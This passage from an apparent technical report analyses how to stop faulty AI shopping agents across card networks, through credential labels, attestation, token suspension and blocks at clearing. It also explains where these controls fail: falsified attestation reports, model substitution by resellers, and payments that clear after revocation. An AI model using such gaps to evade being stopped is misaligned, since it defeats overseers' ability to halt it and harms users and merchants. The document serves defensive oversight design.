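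The simulation did not cover how news of a revocation reaches the other organisations. To cut off one of eight organisations, each of the other seven must decide to do so. This arrangement suits a small group of companies that do not want an outsider to be able to disconnect them, but not a platform whose agents deal with 100,000 verifiers.

### Certificates, labels and stopping issuance

A hierarchy gives each agent one parent, so the groups should match the revocation orders people expect to give. Suppose a platform puts agents into groups of 100 as users sign up, and 3% of agents, at random, run on a faulty model version. The chance that a group contains no faulty agents is 0.97^100, or about 5%. Revoking every group with at least one faulty agent would therefore stop about 95% of the platform's agents. Grouping by model version solves this problem, but doesn't help if the fault is in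 a shopping tool that agents on many versions use.

A label is more flexible. The issuer includes a signed field, such as the model version, in each credential, and an order requires verifiers to refuse any credential with a certain value in that field. One credential can have labels for its model, its tools and its country. If several platforms use the same labels, one order can cover them all. Agents can use their existing credentials again once the order is lifted, whereas restoring them after a group's certificate is revoked means replacing every certificate below it.

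As with a status pointer in a mandate, a verifier whose software does not recognise the label may ignore it and keep accepting the agent. The issuer can avoid this by finding every credential with that label and marking each one as revoked on its status list. If 300,000 revoked agents are scattered across a list of 10 million, the list cannot compress below about 0.24 MB, a size verifiers can easily download.

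The issuer can also stop granting new credentials to the platform or group. Agents could still act until their current credentials expired, so 300,000 agents that each act once a minute would perform about 9 million more acts with hour-long credentials, or 750,000 with five-minute ones. The issuer can stop granting credentials within seconds and without outside help, so it should do this first and then revoke the certificate or label.

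### Visa's identifiers for agents

Visa Intelligent Commerce is a working payment system with such levels. A company must register with the Visa Agent Registry Service, which lets Visa check the signatures of the company's agents when they request payment credentials. Visa also gives the company a token requestor ID to identify it when it requests payment tokens. In Visa's registration interface, the token requestor type must be AI_AGENT.

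Companies can connect as agent providers or agent enablers. An agent provider has its own token requestor ID and runs a single branded agent. An agent enabler uses its ID on behalf of many providers that don't have one, and sends a relationship ID with every request.

Merchants can use Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol to check agents' signatures. Each agent Visa approves gets its own signing key, according to VentureBeat. "Agent" here seems to mean a product, such as a shopping assistant, which could serve millions of users. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025) explains that each signature is tied to one merchant's site and one operation, browsing or paying. A merchant could therefore refuse payments from a suspect agent but still let it read prices.

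Each identifier could serve as an off switch, although Visa documents it for another purpose:

| Identifier | What blocking it could stop in principle | What Visa documents |
|---|---|---|
| AI_AGENT type | Token payments by every company registered under this type | Registration requires this setting |
| Enabler's token requestor ID | Every provider that connects through the enabler | The enabler acts for many providers under one ID |
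| Relationship ID | One provider behind an enabler | The enabler sends it with every request |
| Provider's token requestor ID | One branded agent, for all its users | The provider holds its own ID |
| Trusted Agent Protocol key | One branded agent, at merchants that check signatures and when it requests payment credentials | Merchants and Visa use the key to check signatures |
| Payment token | One user's card, for purchases by one agent | Visa issues the token after the user adds a card |

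Visa's developer guide explains how to register and connect an agent, but not how Visa would block a provider, an enabler or the whole AI_AGENT type. *From bot to buyer* (Forestell, 2025), by Visa's chief product and strategy officer, presents the protocol as a way for merchants to tell legitimate agents from malicious bots. Visa may well have internal procedures for removing a company, but it has not published how quickly they work.

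Blocking a level could also be delayed by stored copies of keys. Visa hosts the directory of agents' public keys, and Cloudflare, a content delivery network, checks signatures for merchants. According to Lohe and Allen, in *Securing agentic commerce*, Cloudflare fetches a key from the directory only if it has no stored copy. If Visa removed a key, merchants behind Cloudflare might keep accepting the agent until Cloudflare discarded its copy. Lohe and Allen give no limit on how long Cloudflare keeps a copy. To meet a five-minute target, Cloudflare would have to refresh its copies at least every five minutes, or Visa would have to notify it when a key is removed.

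None of these identifiers corresponds to a model. Visa's registration form asks for the company's legal name, website, location and contact details, but not for the model its agents use. Visa could therefore block a company but could not find every agent that runs on a faulty model version. If an enabler serves 50 providers and only one uses that version, blocking the enabler's ID would also stop the other 49.

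When the protocol launched, Visa said that its specifications applied to Visa's own network. In September 2026, Visa, Mastercard and the payment company Ant International began work on a shared framework for recognising trusted agents. According to The Straits Times' *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (2026), each will keep its own approval and risk processes. An agent that Visa blocks could therefore still pay through Mastercard unless Mastercard blocks it too.

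### How many harmless agents a broad order stops

If 3% of the platform's 10 million agents run on a faulty model version, an order should target 300,000 agents. A platform-wide order also stops the other 9.7 million, or about 32 harmless agents for each faulty one. A version-level order stops no harmless agents if every label is right. The table shows the effect of wrong labels, assuming the same error rate among faulty and harmless agents.

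| Order | Faulty agents missed | Harmless agents stopped | Harmless agents stopped per faulty one stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole platform | 0 | 9.7 million | 32 |
| Version, all labels right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Version, 1% of labels wrong | 3,000 | 97,000 | 0.33 |
| Version, 10% of labels wrong | 30,000 | 970,000 | 3.6 |

Even with one label in ten wrong, the version-level order stops far fewer harmless agents than a platform-wide order, but the faulty agents it misses may matter more. In the earlier example, a needless stop of the whole platform cost $2 million, or 20 cents an agent, and a real fault did $50 million of harm. At that rate, stopping the 9.7 million harmless agents would cost $1.94 million. If the harm is spread evenly across the faulty agents, stopping the whole platform is worth that cost once the version-level order would miss more than 3.9% of them.

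The platform can start with the version-level order and then test the agents that are still running. At the 3.9% threshold, about 11,600 faulty agents would remain, or 0.12% of those still running. If investigators check about 2,500 running agents at random and find none on the faulty version, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 11,600 were missed. To do this, they need a way to find out which model an agent is really using.

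### Why a model label may be wrong

Platforms often change models, so the model label on a credential may soon be out of date. Surapani and colleagues list a change of model among the events that should trigger revocation, after which the agent would need a new credential. If credentials last an hour and the issuer asks for the model version at each renewal, an honest platform's labels are never more than an hour out of date. Agents that modify themselves need more care. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) proposes giving each generation of such an agent a separate identity and preventing the agent from reusing old authority if it returns to an earlier version.

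A platform may also not know which model it is using. Most platforms reach models through another company's servers, and that company can save money by sending some requests to a cheaper model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 model services from three unofficial resellers. In 11 of them (45.83%), the responses did not match the fingerprint of the advertised model. Unofficial resellers often hide who runs them, so this rate probably overstates the problem at established companies. A reseller that passes the test can also switch models the next day.

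Many agents use several models, for example one to plan and another to read images. Their labels have to list every model they may call. An order against any of those models then stops the agent, even if it could work without that model. The platform could remove the faulty model and ask for a new credential that omits it, but verifiers would have to trust that the platform had actually removed the model.

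Labels are least reliable for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *API-TAIL* (2026), a study of how to detect substituted models, examined 21 services offering the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B and 15 offering Gemma-4-31B-it. No single issuer covers all the agents that use these models, so an order has to reach every platform separately. An agent that someone runs at home may have no label. Users can also retrain an open-weight model, and *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) counts the retrained variant as a different model from the original. The variant may still have the original's fault, so its label should also name the model it came from.

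If the developer of a closed model is the only one running it, the developer can more simply withdraw the faulty version from its own servers. This stops that version everywhere, even where labels are wrong. The agents may then switch to a backup model and continue with the same credentials. That is fine if the fault was only in the model, but not if the model has already written harmful instructions into the agents' stored notes.

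### Detecting the model from its answers

An auditor can test whether a label names the right model by sending the service questions and checking its replies. The API-TAIL method runs the named model on the auditor's own computer and calculates how unlikely that model would be to write each reply. It adjusts for how random the service's replies are, then counts those that are still very unlikely. A count that is too high suggests that another model wrote some of the replies.

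The team simulated services that sent 10% of requests to a substitute model, and audited each with 200 questions. The method caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. When the substitute was the previous release of the same model, the detection rate ranged from 0% to 69%. This was the hardest case, and it matters most for a version-level order because enforcing one requires distinguishing one release from the next. The tests covered substitution rates only up to 25%, so a platform that ignored an order and kept using the old version for every request might be easier to catch.

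The auditor needs a copy of the model, so for a closed model only the developer, or someone it trusts, can run this test. Other auditors see only what users see. According to *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026), checks based only on a model's output or style often fail against realistic substitutions.

### Attestation and its limits

Attestation lets an organisation check a signed report of what an agent is running instead of relying on what the platform says. In the software Nguyen and Husain released, the issuer can write the approved model, tools and system prompt into the agent's identity token. Each request must then include a signed report of what the agent is running now, which the receiving organisation compares with the token.

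In the simulation, an attacker replaced the approved model with GPT-3.5-Turbo. The check stopped every attack. Without it, they all succeeded, because the new model performed the task normally and gave no sign of the change. But the check could read the model's identity directly, because the whole simulation ran in one program. In the released software, the computer that hosts the agent reports the model's identity, and an attacker who controls that computer can falsify the report. If the host calls a model over the internet, it can also report only which model it requested, not which one responded.

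Special hardware can make the report harder to falsify. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes processors with a protected region that even the computer's operating system cannot read or change. The processor signs a fingerprint of the code in that region and a fresh random number from the verifier, so an old report can't be reused. The fingerprint proves which code is running but not that the code is safe. This limitation matters less for a version-level order, because investigators already know which version is faulty.

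Physical attacks can also sometimes extract data from the hardware's protected region. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that the verifier also has to trust the chip maker's keys and firmware, and that the method depends on particular graphics processors (GPUs). It does not work on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, which also run AI models.

Song proposes a mathematical proof that needs no trusted hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment, or sealed fingerprint, to its model. It can then prove that each response came from that model without revealing the model. For a very small model with 0.6 billion parameters, one proof took 450 seconds on a GPU, so an agent that acts once a minute would need seven or eight GPUs to prove every response. At the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens (pieces of words) in each response and still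 pass the check.

Checking responses at random takes less compute. As with the test requests that check for revocation, about 300 checks are enough to detect a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence. At 450 seconds each, 300 proofs would take 37.5 GPU-hours, though proofs for the much larger models that most agents use would take far longer. The provider must not know in advance which responses it will have to prove.

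In *Agent Authenticator*, an agent that fails a repeated attestation loses its credential automatically. A platform would do better to suspend the credential first, since a fault in the attestation service could otherwise revoke the credentials of many healthy agents.

Attestation can also help when only some agents have it. Suppose 80% of the platform's agents have attested labels, and the faulty version is equally common among agents with and without them. In a severe emergency, an order could cover every agent attested as running that version and every agent with no attestation. The order would stop all 300,000 faulty agents and 1.94 million harmless ones, or about 6.5 harmless agents for each faulty one instead of 32. Platforms would also have a reason to adopt attestation, because their attested agents could keep working unless they ran the faulty version.

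## Suspending, resuming and deleting an agent's payment token

A card network can stop a payment token by changing one record in its own database, because nearly every card payment passes through the network for approval. The network doesn't have to notify merchants, and merchants don't need software to check for revocation. In an emergency, finding the right tokens quickly is harder than stopping them.

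### How a payment token works

EMVCo, a standards body owned by the major card networks, publishes the common framework for payment tokens. A token has the format of a card number, so merchants' existing systems can process it. The token service provider keeps a secure database, the token vault, that records which card each token stands for. The provider also restricts each token's use, for example to one device, merchant or type of sale.

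A typical online payment has five steps:

1. The token requestor obtains a cryptogram, a one-time code computed with a secret key, which shows that the payment comes from the token's rightful user.
2. The merchant sends the token, the cryptogram and the amount through its own bank to the card network.
3. The network checks the token's state, its restrictions and the cryptogram.
4. If all three are in order, the network replaces the token with the card number and asks the card issuer to approve the payment.
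5. The card issuer approves or declines, and the network passes the answer back without revealing the card number.

A suspended token fails at step 3 the next time anyone tries to pay with it.

### Four states and who can change them

| State | What it means | Who can put a token in this state |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive | The token exists but cannot pay yet | The token service provider, when a token requestor asks for a token |
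| Active | The token can pay | The card issuer, once the cardholder has proved their identity |
| Suspended | The network declines every new payment until the suspension ends | The card issuer, the token requestor or, for some tokens, the cardholder |
| Deleted | The network declines every new payment permanently | The card issuer, the token requestor or the cardholder |

The details of these general rules vary by network. Mastercard, for example, calls a token "unmapped" until it has linked the token to a card, and automatically suspends some phone tokens after too many wrong PINs. It keeps a deleted token linked to the card to finish processing payments it has already approved.

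The merchant sees only that the payment failed. Mastercard's documentation for card issuers lists no special code for a suspended token, and merchants often receive a general code used for many kinds of refusal, such as 05, "do not honour". An agent that receives this code may try again later or switch to another of the user's cards. A specific code for a stopped agent would let the merchant close the order, but it would also warn a thief that someone had noticed the theft. The network could instead send the reason only to the agent platform, unless the platform is also under suspicion.

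### Each party lifts only its own suspension

Several parties can suspend the same Mastercard token at once, and each can lift only its own suspension. Suppose an agent platform suspends a token at 9:00 and the card issuer also suspends it at 9:10. If the platform lifts its suspension at 10:00, the token stays suspended until the card issuer lifts its own. An attacker who takes over the platform therefore can't undo the card issuer's suspension.

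The rule also makes recovery slower. If a platform suspends 10 million tokens and banks separately suspend 5% of them, 500,000 agents still cannot pay after the platform lifts its suspension.

Mastercard accepts suspensions of card-on-file tokens, which a merchant or other company stores for later purchases, only from the card issuer and the token requestor, so a cardholder has to ask one of them. If the issuer suspends a token at the cardholder's request and also suspects fraud, both suspensions appear under the issuer's single code. The issuer should therefore keep its own record of the reasons, or it may lift the cardholder's suspension when it closes the fraud case.

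Mastercard has no code for a suspension by the network itself or by a public authority. Either would have to act through a bank or a token requestor, which could then lift the suspension.

Apple Pay is an exception, because a card issuer can override a cardholder's suspension, and a cardholder can't add one after the issuer has suspended the token. Agent tokens should not work this way, because a user who no longer trusts an agent should be able to keep its token suspended even after the issuer is willing to resume it.

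### Visa's token and its separate instruction

According to Visa, once a user enrolls a card in Visa Intelligent Commerce, the agent platform needs to keep only an identifier for the token, not the 16-digit token itself. The platform must request payment credentials from Visa for each purchase, so Visa can refuse before the merchant receives anything.

A purchase requires both the token and an instruction that the user has approved. Visa lets the user change or cancel an instruction without deleting the token, so a user with one instruction for shoes and another for groceries can cancel the shoe instruction and still receive the groceries. The *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* (2025) from Cybersource, a payment company that Visa owns, requires each instruction to have a spending limit, a description and an expiry time, while a preferred merchant is optional.

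To get credentials for a purchase, the agent sends the instruction's number, the merchant's name, web address and country, and the exact total. The credentials cover only that amount at that merchant.

Cancelling an instruction is of limited use in an emergency. Cybersource documents it for a user who abandons a purchase before the agent has used the credentials. The agent sends the cancellation request, so a faulty agent might never send it. The cancellation may also stay pending until the cardholder authenticates, and the cardholder might be asleep.

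Cybersource's guide also requires an identifier from the user's authentication to cancel an instruction, but makes it optional when creating one. Reversing these requirements would be safer. The platform or the card issuer should be able to cancel without the user, since a mistaken cancellation does much less harm than an unwanted purchase.

### What happens to the instruction when the token stops

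Basis Theory's *Agentic Credentials for Purchases* describes an older service that connects agents to both Visa and Mastercard. According to the guide, suspending a token may cause the network to cancel the token's instruction. The guide describes no way to reinstate the instruction, so the user may have to approve a new one after the suspension ends.

This would make a mistaken suspension more costly. If asking millions of users for approval again raised the cost of a needless platform-wide stop from $2 million to $10 million, the 3.8% threshold calculated earlier would rise to 16.7%. Networks could avoid the added cost by pausing instructions while the token is suspended.

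An instruction's displayed status can also be misleading. When a user removes a card from Basis Theory's service, the instructions for that card keep their old status, although requests for credentials fail. An expired instruction still appears as approved. To confirm that an agent can no longer buy anything, the platform should request credentials and check that the network rejects the request.

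The service also lets a user enrol the same card twice. Removing one enrolment may leave the agent with another, so the card issuer should search for every token on the card.

### Mastercard's tokens and the search by card number

According to Basis Theory's guide, a Mastercard Agent Pay user confirms the card on a page that Mastercard hosts. Fourez explains that the agent can enter a one-time version of the token in a merchant's ordinary checkout form, so the merchant does not need a new payment system.

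Fourez and Haymond (2025) write in *Making agentic AI commerce a reality with embedded, trusted payments* that these tokens use the same technology as Mastercard's mobile and online payments. Card issuers can therefore probably manage them with the tools they already use for phone wallets, although Mastercard's documentation for those tools does not mention AI agents.

The procedure in Mastercard's *Token Life Cycle Management* starts with a customer who has lost a phone:

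1. The customer calls the bank and identifies the card.
2. A bank employee searches by card number and receives a reference for each token on that card.
3. The employee sends the reference of the token to be stopped, with a reason for suspending it.
4. Mastercard confirms the suspension, and the bank tells the customer.

Resuming or deleting a token works the same way, except that nobody can restore a deleted token.

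Banks need to adapt this procedure for agents by leaving two filters out of the token search. *Token Lifecycle Management*, a guide from the card payment processor SoFi Tech Solutions, recommends that the first search use a filter that returns only tokens stored on devices such as phones and watches. That filter would miss an agent's token if the platform keeps the token on a server, as it probably does. The other filter excludes tokens that the user has removed from an app but that remain active at Mastercard.

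The permitted reasons for a suspension are a lost device, a stolen device, fraud and "other". A bank would have to record a faulty agent as "other" and could add a comment of up to 500 characters. If each bank words that comment differently, it will be hard to tell later which suspensions came from the same emergency. The platform should give every bank the same incident number to include in the comment.

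A bank can also restrict a token without suspending it. Mastercard offers daily spending limits and lists of permitted or blocked merchants, types of business and countries. If an agent keeps ordering from one fraudulent shop, blocking that shop may be enough. But Mastercard says these controls are applied after the cardholder is authenticated, so they may be too slow for an emergency.

### How a deleted token can stay active

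Mastercard's delete request has an optional setting called DeleteFromConsumerApp. The name is misleading, because "true" removes the token only from the user's device or the token requestor. The token stays active on Mastercard's platform, and existing arrangements such as subscriptions continue. "False" deletes the token in both places.

SoFi Tech Solutions explains that the first option lets a user reinstall a wallet and recover the token without enrolling the card again. This is convenient for someone who deleted an app by mistake, but risky after an attack on an agent platform, because the user has to trust that the platform removed the token and that nobody copied it. If the agent had signed the user up for an unwanted $30 monthly subscription, the charges could also continue.

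An emergency order should therefore always set DeleteFromConsumerApp to "false". Leaving it out is unsafe because Mastercard does not document a default.

Replacing the card may not stop the agent either. According to SoFi Tech Solutions, a token often lasts longer than the card it stands for, which gives the bank time to attach it to the replacement. A bank can move every token on an old card to the new one with a single request. Customers then don't have to update their details at every shop, but an agent's token would move too unless the bank deleted it first.

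### Stripe's Shared Payment Tokens

The payment processor Stripe offers a narrower token, the Shared Payment Token, which works for one seller, up to a maximum amount and until a set time. An agent platform requests the token from Stripe. The seller then sends it to Stripe, which charges the user's saved payment method. The platform can revoke the token before the seller uses it, without affecting the user's card or other purchases.

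This combines the limits of a Visa instruction with the credentials for a particular sale. In a similar arrangement, Adyen stores the card details and issues a token for the agent to pass to the merchant.

Revoking a Shared Payment Token does not prevent the platform from requesting another one from the same saved card. To stop an agent completely, Stripe or the platform also has to block new tokens. Stripe's tokens are separate from those of the card networks, so a bank cannot suspend one and can only decline the resulting charge or block the card.

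### Stopping every token from one platform

If a fault affects a whole platform, the order should name the platform's token requestor ID or the particular agent. Neither Visa's developer pages for Intelligent Commerce nor Mastercard's token interface describes such an order. Either network may have a private procedure, but a bank or regulator that does not know about it cannot include it in its plans.

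In Mastercard's interface, each request to suspend or delete covers one token. A bank can filter the results for a card by requestor ID and look up the name of the company an ID belongs to, but it can't list all of that company's tokens. Enfuce's *Token Lifecycle Management via API* likewise describes controlling individual Visa and Mastercard tokens by reference.

Suppose a bank has issued 5 million Mastercard cards, and 200,000 of them have tokens from the faulty platform. If the bank does not know which cards, it must make 5 million searches and 200,000 suspensions. At 100 requests a second, this takes more than 14 hours. Suppose also that each agent acts once a minute and that one action in 1,000 is a $50 purchase. The agents would place about $4.3 million of orders, wanted and unwanted, before the bank finished.

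If the bank had kept a list of token references by requestor, it would have to send only the 200,000 suspension requests. These would take about 33 minutes, during which orders would total about $170,000. To finish in five minutes, the bank would have to send 667 requests a second.

The platform knows which tokens it requested, so it can begin suspending them without searching. To suspend 10 million tokens in five minutes, it would need to send about 33,000 requests a second. This depends on the platform's cooperation, and an attacker who controls the platform could withhold the requests.

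A card-issuing bank has a faster option that doesn't change any token's state. Payment requests can carry the requestor ID to the bank, so it can add a rule to its approval system that declines every payment from that platform. The bank can remove the rule just as easily. But thousands of banks would each have to add the rule, and the network may not have it when approving payments on a bank's behalf.

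The network is the best place for such a rule because it already looks up every token before asking the bank. An order could contain:

- the token requestor ID and, where several providers share that ID, the provider's own identifier
- the agent or model version, if the network has a reliable record of it
- a start time and a time for review
- who gave the order, and who may lift it

The network would then refuse matching payments without changing 10 million individual records. It should keep this block separate from suspensions ordered by banks and users, so that a token a user had suspended for another reason would stay suspended when the network lifted the block.

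### Which action to take

Until the networks document such an order, the people responding to a fault can choose from four main actions. Cancelling the instruction may come too late if the agent already has credentials for the purchase. Suspending the token can still stop that payment if the network has not yet approved it.

| Action | When to choose it | What may continue | How to restore service |
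|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel the instruction | The user no longer wants one purchase, and the agent platform is working normally | The user's other instructions, and a purchase for which the agent already has credentials | The user approves a new instruction |
| Suspend the token | Someone suspects a fault or theft but does not yet know the cause | Payments with the user's card and its other tokens | Everyone who suspended the token lifts their suspension, and the user may have to approve new instructions |
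| Delete the token at the network as well as in the app | An attacker controls the platform, or the user has stopped using the agent for good | Purchases through a second enrolment of the same card | The user enrols the card again |
| Block the card | The agent or a thief has the real card number | Purchases with the user's other cards, and with tokens the bank moves to the replacement card | The bank issues a new card, and the user updates any merchant that stored the old number |

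## Payments that can go through after the token is revoked

A card payment has three stages. In authorisation, the card issuer approves the amount, usually within seconds. In clearing, the merchant's bank sends the card network the final charge, often once the goods have shipped. In settlement, the banks pay each other. The network checks a token's state during authorisation, so suspending the token stops new approvals, but payments already approved normally still clear and settle.

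For agents that buy online, the main gaps in revocation are payments the network approves while the card issuer is down, orders that merchants charge days after approval, stored card details, and services that keep those details up to date. Offline approval by a chip card matters much less because it needs a physical terminal.

### Sales without an immediate check

A chip card can approve a small payment offline. The chip and the terminal compare the amount with their stored limits, the chip signs the approval, and the merchant sends the charge for clearing later. Under Mastercard's *Transaction Processing Rules*, the card issuer must accept that charge when it arrives. An agent on a website can't pay this way because it has no chip to insert, but an agent that controlled a phone wallet at a till might be able to. Card issuers can prevent offline payments after revocation by requiring online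 approval for every payment with an agent's token.

A floor limit has a similar effect, because a merchant may accept a payment below it without asking the card issuer. Visa (2024) omits the amounts from its public rules. The limit is generally zero for online sales, and higher limits remain mainly at terminals with poor connections, such as in car parks and toll booths. Until April 2024, Visa required merchants without chip readers to check payments below the limit against a list of bad card numbers, the Card Recovery Bulletin. According to Marqeta's *26.Q4 Articles Under Development* (2026), Visa scheduled the bulletin's retirement for October 2026, which suggests that few merchants still need it.

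Some merchants skip approval and send a charge straight to clearing. Mastercard introduced a $0.09 fee for each such charge in spring 2026, according to Leitman (2026). The fee is too small to deter a dishonest merchant, so the better protection is a chargeback, in which the card issuer takes the money back through the network.

A merchant that has lost its connection can also complete a sale and ask for approval later. Visa allows 24 hours for this, or four days for trains, buses and local public transport. If someone suspends the token in the meantime, the network refuses the late request, but the customer has already received the service, such as a train journey or an in-flight meal. The merchant usually bears the loss. An online shop that loses its payment connection faces the same risk if it delivers a download before the payment is approved. It can avoid this by holding orders from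 agents until the connection returns.

### When the card issuer does not answer

In stand-in processing, the network approves or refuses payments for a card issuer that it can't reach. Visa does this when the issuer has not replied within 10 seconds, or 5 seconds in Europe. The network limits how much and how often each card can spend. Mastercard requires every issuer to use the service and makes the issuer liable for whatever the network approves.

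A suspended token should fail even during stand-in, because the network looks up the token before it contacts the card issuer. But Mastercard's stand-in rule specifically requires checks of security codes, chip codes and proof of authentication, not of token state. A card issuer should therefore test this by suspending a test token, disconnecting its approval system for that card and trying to pay with the token.

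If the check works, the network can refuse a revoked payment token while the card issuer is down, and no merchant has to receive a revocation notice. This is an advantage over access tokens that verifiers validate on their own, but it disappears if a domestic network approves the payment without consulting the token service provider.

A rule that exists only in the card issuer's approval system, such as a block on every payment from one platform, may not apply during stand-in processing.

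Stand-in limits reduce the damage but do not prevent it. Mastercard lets issuers of standard US debit cards set cumulative limits as low as $50 on the first day and $200 over four days. At those limits, agents using the 200,000 affected cards in the earlier example could still spend $10 million on the first day and $40 million over four days, at the bank's risk. The bank can also lower the limit on a single online purchase, for which Mastercard's rule gives no minimum, but this would also affect customers who shop for themselves. The bank can't set any stand-in limit for credit cards below Mastercard's default.

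A better remedy is to put the rule on the network. In September 2025, Mastercard announced On-Demand Decisioning, which lets a card issuer set, on Mastercard's network, its own criteria for approving and declining payments. If those criteria can include the token requestor ID and apply during stand-in, the bank could block the platform with one rule.

Mastercard can also decline some or all stand-in requests for a range of card numbers in which it detects fraud. If agent tokens had their own number range, Mastercard could in principle decline their stand-in requests this way without affecting other cards.

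### Visa's exception files

An exception file is a list of card numbers that the network treats differently on the card issuer's behalf, usually by refusing their payments. Visa requires issuers to list any card that is lost, stolen or counterfeit, or whose payments must always be refused. Marqeta's *Card Network Certifications* describes two files, one for authorisation and one for clearing.

For Marqeta's customers, Visa by default checks the authorisation file only during stand-in. A card issuer can ask Visa to check it for every payment, which would also protect against a mistake in the issuer's own system.

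Visa checks the clearing file at all times, and on April 17, 2026 it switched this service on for all card issuers. If a card is in the file, Visa blocks the charge even when the merchant already has approval. Revocation can therefore reach the clearing stage too, but the file has several drawbacks for stopping an agent:

- It lists card numbers, so stopping one agent this way also stops the user's own purchases.
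- Visa adds a card only if the card issuer reports it as lost, stolen, closed or invalid, or tells merchants to keep the card. The general code "do not honour" does not qualify.
- If the card issuer approves a payment on a listed card by mistake, Visa may downgrade the listing, and the card then loses its protection at clearing.
- Visa charges $0.05 a month for each card in the file, or $10,000 a month for 200,000 cards.

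Blocking a charge at clearing also shifts the loss to a merchant that may have shipped the goods in good faith. This is reasonable when the shop is fraudulent, but other merchants would stop trusting approvals if card issuers did it often. For an ordinary agent fault, stopping orders before they ship is fairer.

### Orders approved but not yet charged

Merchants often get approval when a customer orders and charge the card when they ship, which is called delayed capture. Under Mastercard's rules, the merchant's bank must send the charge within 30 days of a preauthorisation, which the merchant uses when the amount or the sale is still uncertain, or within 7 days of a final authorisation. One approval can cover several shipments, which Visa also allows for online orders if the merchant warns the customer in advance and reports the amount of each shipment.

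These waiting orders can be worth far more than the purchases agents make during the revocation window. At the earlier rate of $500,000 of orders a minute, the platform's 10 million agents would order $2.5 million of goods during a five-minute window. But if merchants charge cards an average of one day after approval, $720 million of orders are waiting at any moment. If 3% of the agents are faulty, they placed about $21.6 million of those orders.

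Suspending the token stops the merchant from extending an approval. On Mastercard's network, a merchant can extend a preauthorisation by sending another, even for a zero amount, but the network would refuse a request that used a suspended token. If the merchant charges the card after the approval has expired, Mastercard treats the approved amount as zero and the card issuer can charge back the payment.

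To stop an order that is still waiting, the merchant has to cancel it and send a reversal, which releases the money reserved on the user's card. The platform should send each merchant the numbers of the suspect orders as soon as it suspends the tokens. The platform probably already has these numbers, since Visa's *Release Notes* describe an interface through which platforms report orders, shipping and cancellations.

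Merchants have only a weak financial reason to send reversals promptly. According to PayPal's *Spring 2026 Release Guide* (2026), Mastercard charges a fee if a merchant has neither charged nor reversed a preauthorisation within 30 days. The European fee, which began in October 2026, is 0.28% for payments of €12 or more, or €1.12 on a €400 order. A merchant can therefore leave the user's money reserved until day 29 without paying the fee.

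### Subscriptions and replacement card numbers

In a merchant-initiated payment, such as a monthly subscription, the merchant charges stored card details without the customer taking part. Each charge still needs approval, so the network refuses it if the merchant uses the agent's suspended token. But the charge can go through if the merchant stored the real card number or obtained its own token for the card.

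A refusal may also be temporary. According to PayPal's guide, Visa allows 20 retries in 30 days after most refusals. If the card issuer lifts the suspension within that time, the next retry may succeed, and the user would then pay for a subscription the agent should not have started.

Visa has more precise codes than the general one for stopping payments. R0 stops a payment, R1 means the customer has withdrawn permission for charges, and R3 means the customer has withdrawn all such permissions. After any of these codes, the merchant must not try the same card details again. A card issuer should therefore send R1 for an unwanted subscription and keep the general code for a suspension it expects to lift.

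The card issuer also needs to know which subscriptions the agent started. Visa recommends that merchants link every later charge to the customer's original payment with an identifier. If merchants do this, the card issuer can find the subscriptions that began with the agent's token and stop them without blocking the user's other payments, such as an electricity bill.

Mastercard also scheduled a change for October 16, 2026 to how it handles charges on tokens that users have deleted from a device wallet. Marqeta summarizes the change only as simplifying approval processing, without saying whether the charges succeed. An emergency order should therefore still delete the token at the network as well as in the app.

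Replacing the card may not end a subscription either. The card issuer can send the new number or expiry date to an account updater, a network service that passes the details to merchants that stored the old card. This keeps wanted subscriptions running, but it also gives the new details to merchants the agent signed up with.

Updater services are becoming a standard part of card acceptance. PayPal reports that Visa added its updater to a bundle of services for US merchants in April 2026 and for Canadian merchants in June. Mastercard's updater is in a similar US bundle. Merchants pay for the bundle whether or not they use the updater, so they have little reason to leave it off.

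A card issuer can report the old account as closed instead of supplying the new number, but then every merchant loses the user's details. It is usually better to let the updates continue and place stop orders on the subscriptions the agent started. If the issuer can't tell which ones the agent started, it should ask the user before it sends any merchant the new number.

### One suspended token, a $400 order and a subscription

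Suppose an agent orders a $400 tent on June 1 with a Mastercard token, and the merchant obtains a preauthorisation. The agent also signs the user up for a streaming service that costs $30 a month. The card issuer suspends the token on June 3. The tent merchant, which has not been told about the suspension, ships the tent on June 5.

| Charge | What happens | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| $400, sent for clearing on June 5 | It clears, because the merchant has a valid approval | The user, if the mandate allowed the purchase; otherwise it depends on the dispute |
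| $400, sent for clearing after July 1 | It may clear at first, but the card issuer can charge it back | The merchant |
| $30, charged to the agent's token while it is suspended | The network refuses it | The streaming service, for anything it has already supplied |
| $30, charged to the real card number | It clears unless the card issuer has placed a stop order | The user, unless a dispute succeeds |

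If the tent was outside the mandate, the user can dispute the charge as unauthorised. US law limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but it is unclear whether a purchase by an agent the user appointed would count as unauthorised. If the dispute succeeds, the merchant usually bears the loss on an online sale, but the card issuer usually bears it if the cardholder was authenticated for that purchase. The agent platform pays only if it has agreed to or a court orders it to.

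If the merchant had received a message on June 3, it could have kept the tent and reversed the approval, leaving the parties with only the subscription to sort out.

### Settings for agent tokens

Card issuers and networks could narrow these gaps by treating agent tokens differently from ordinary cards. The most useful change would be to refuse all stand-in approvals for agent tokens. Mastercard would have to change its rules to allow this, because issuers can't currently opt out of stand-in approvals for agent tokens alone.

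The drawback is that purchases would fail whenever a card issuer was down. Under Mastercard's general standard for some debit and cash machine payments, an issuer is substandard if its faults cause more than 2% of those payments to fail for two months in a row. At that rate, about one agent purchase in 50 would fail on the first attempt. An agent can usually try again in an hour, whereas a shopper at a till may have to leave without the goods. The network could make exceptions, up to a small limit, for urgent purchases such as a same-day train ticket.

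Approvals for agent tokens should also expire sooner, for example after 24 hours. A merchant that ships after the approval expires would need a new one, which the network would refuse if the token had been suspended. Some legitimate orders would fail because the user had spent the money in the meantime, so merchants that make goods to order may need approvals that last longer.

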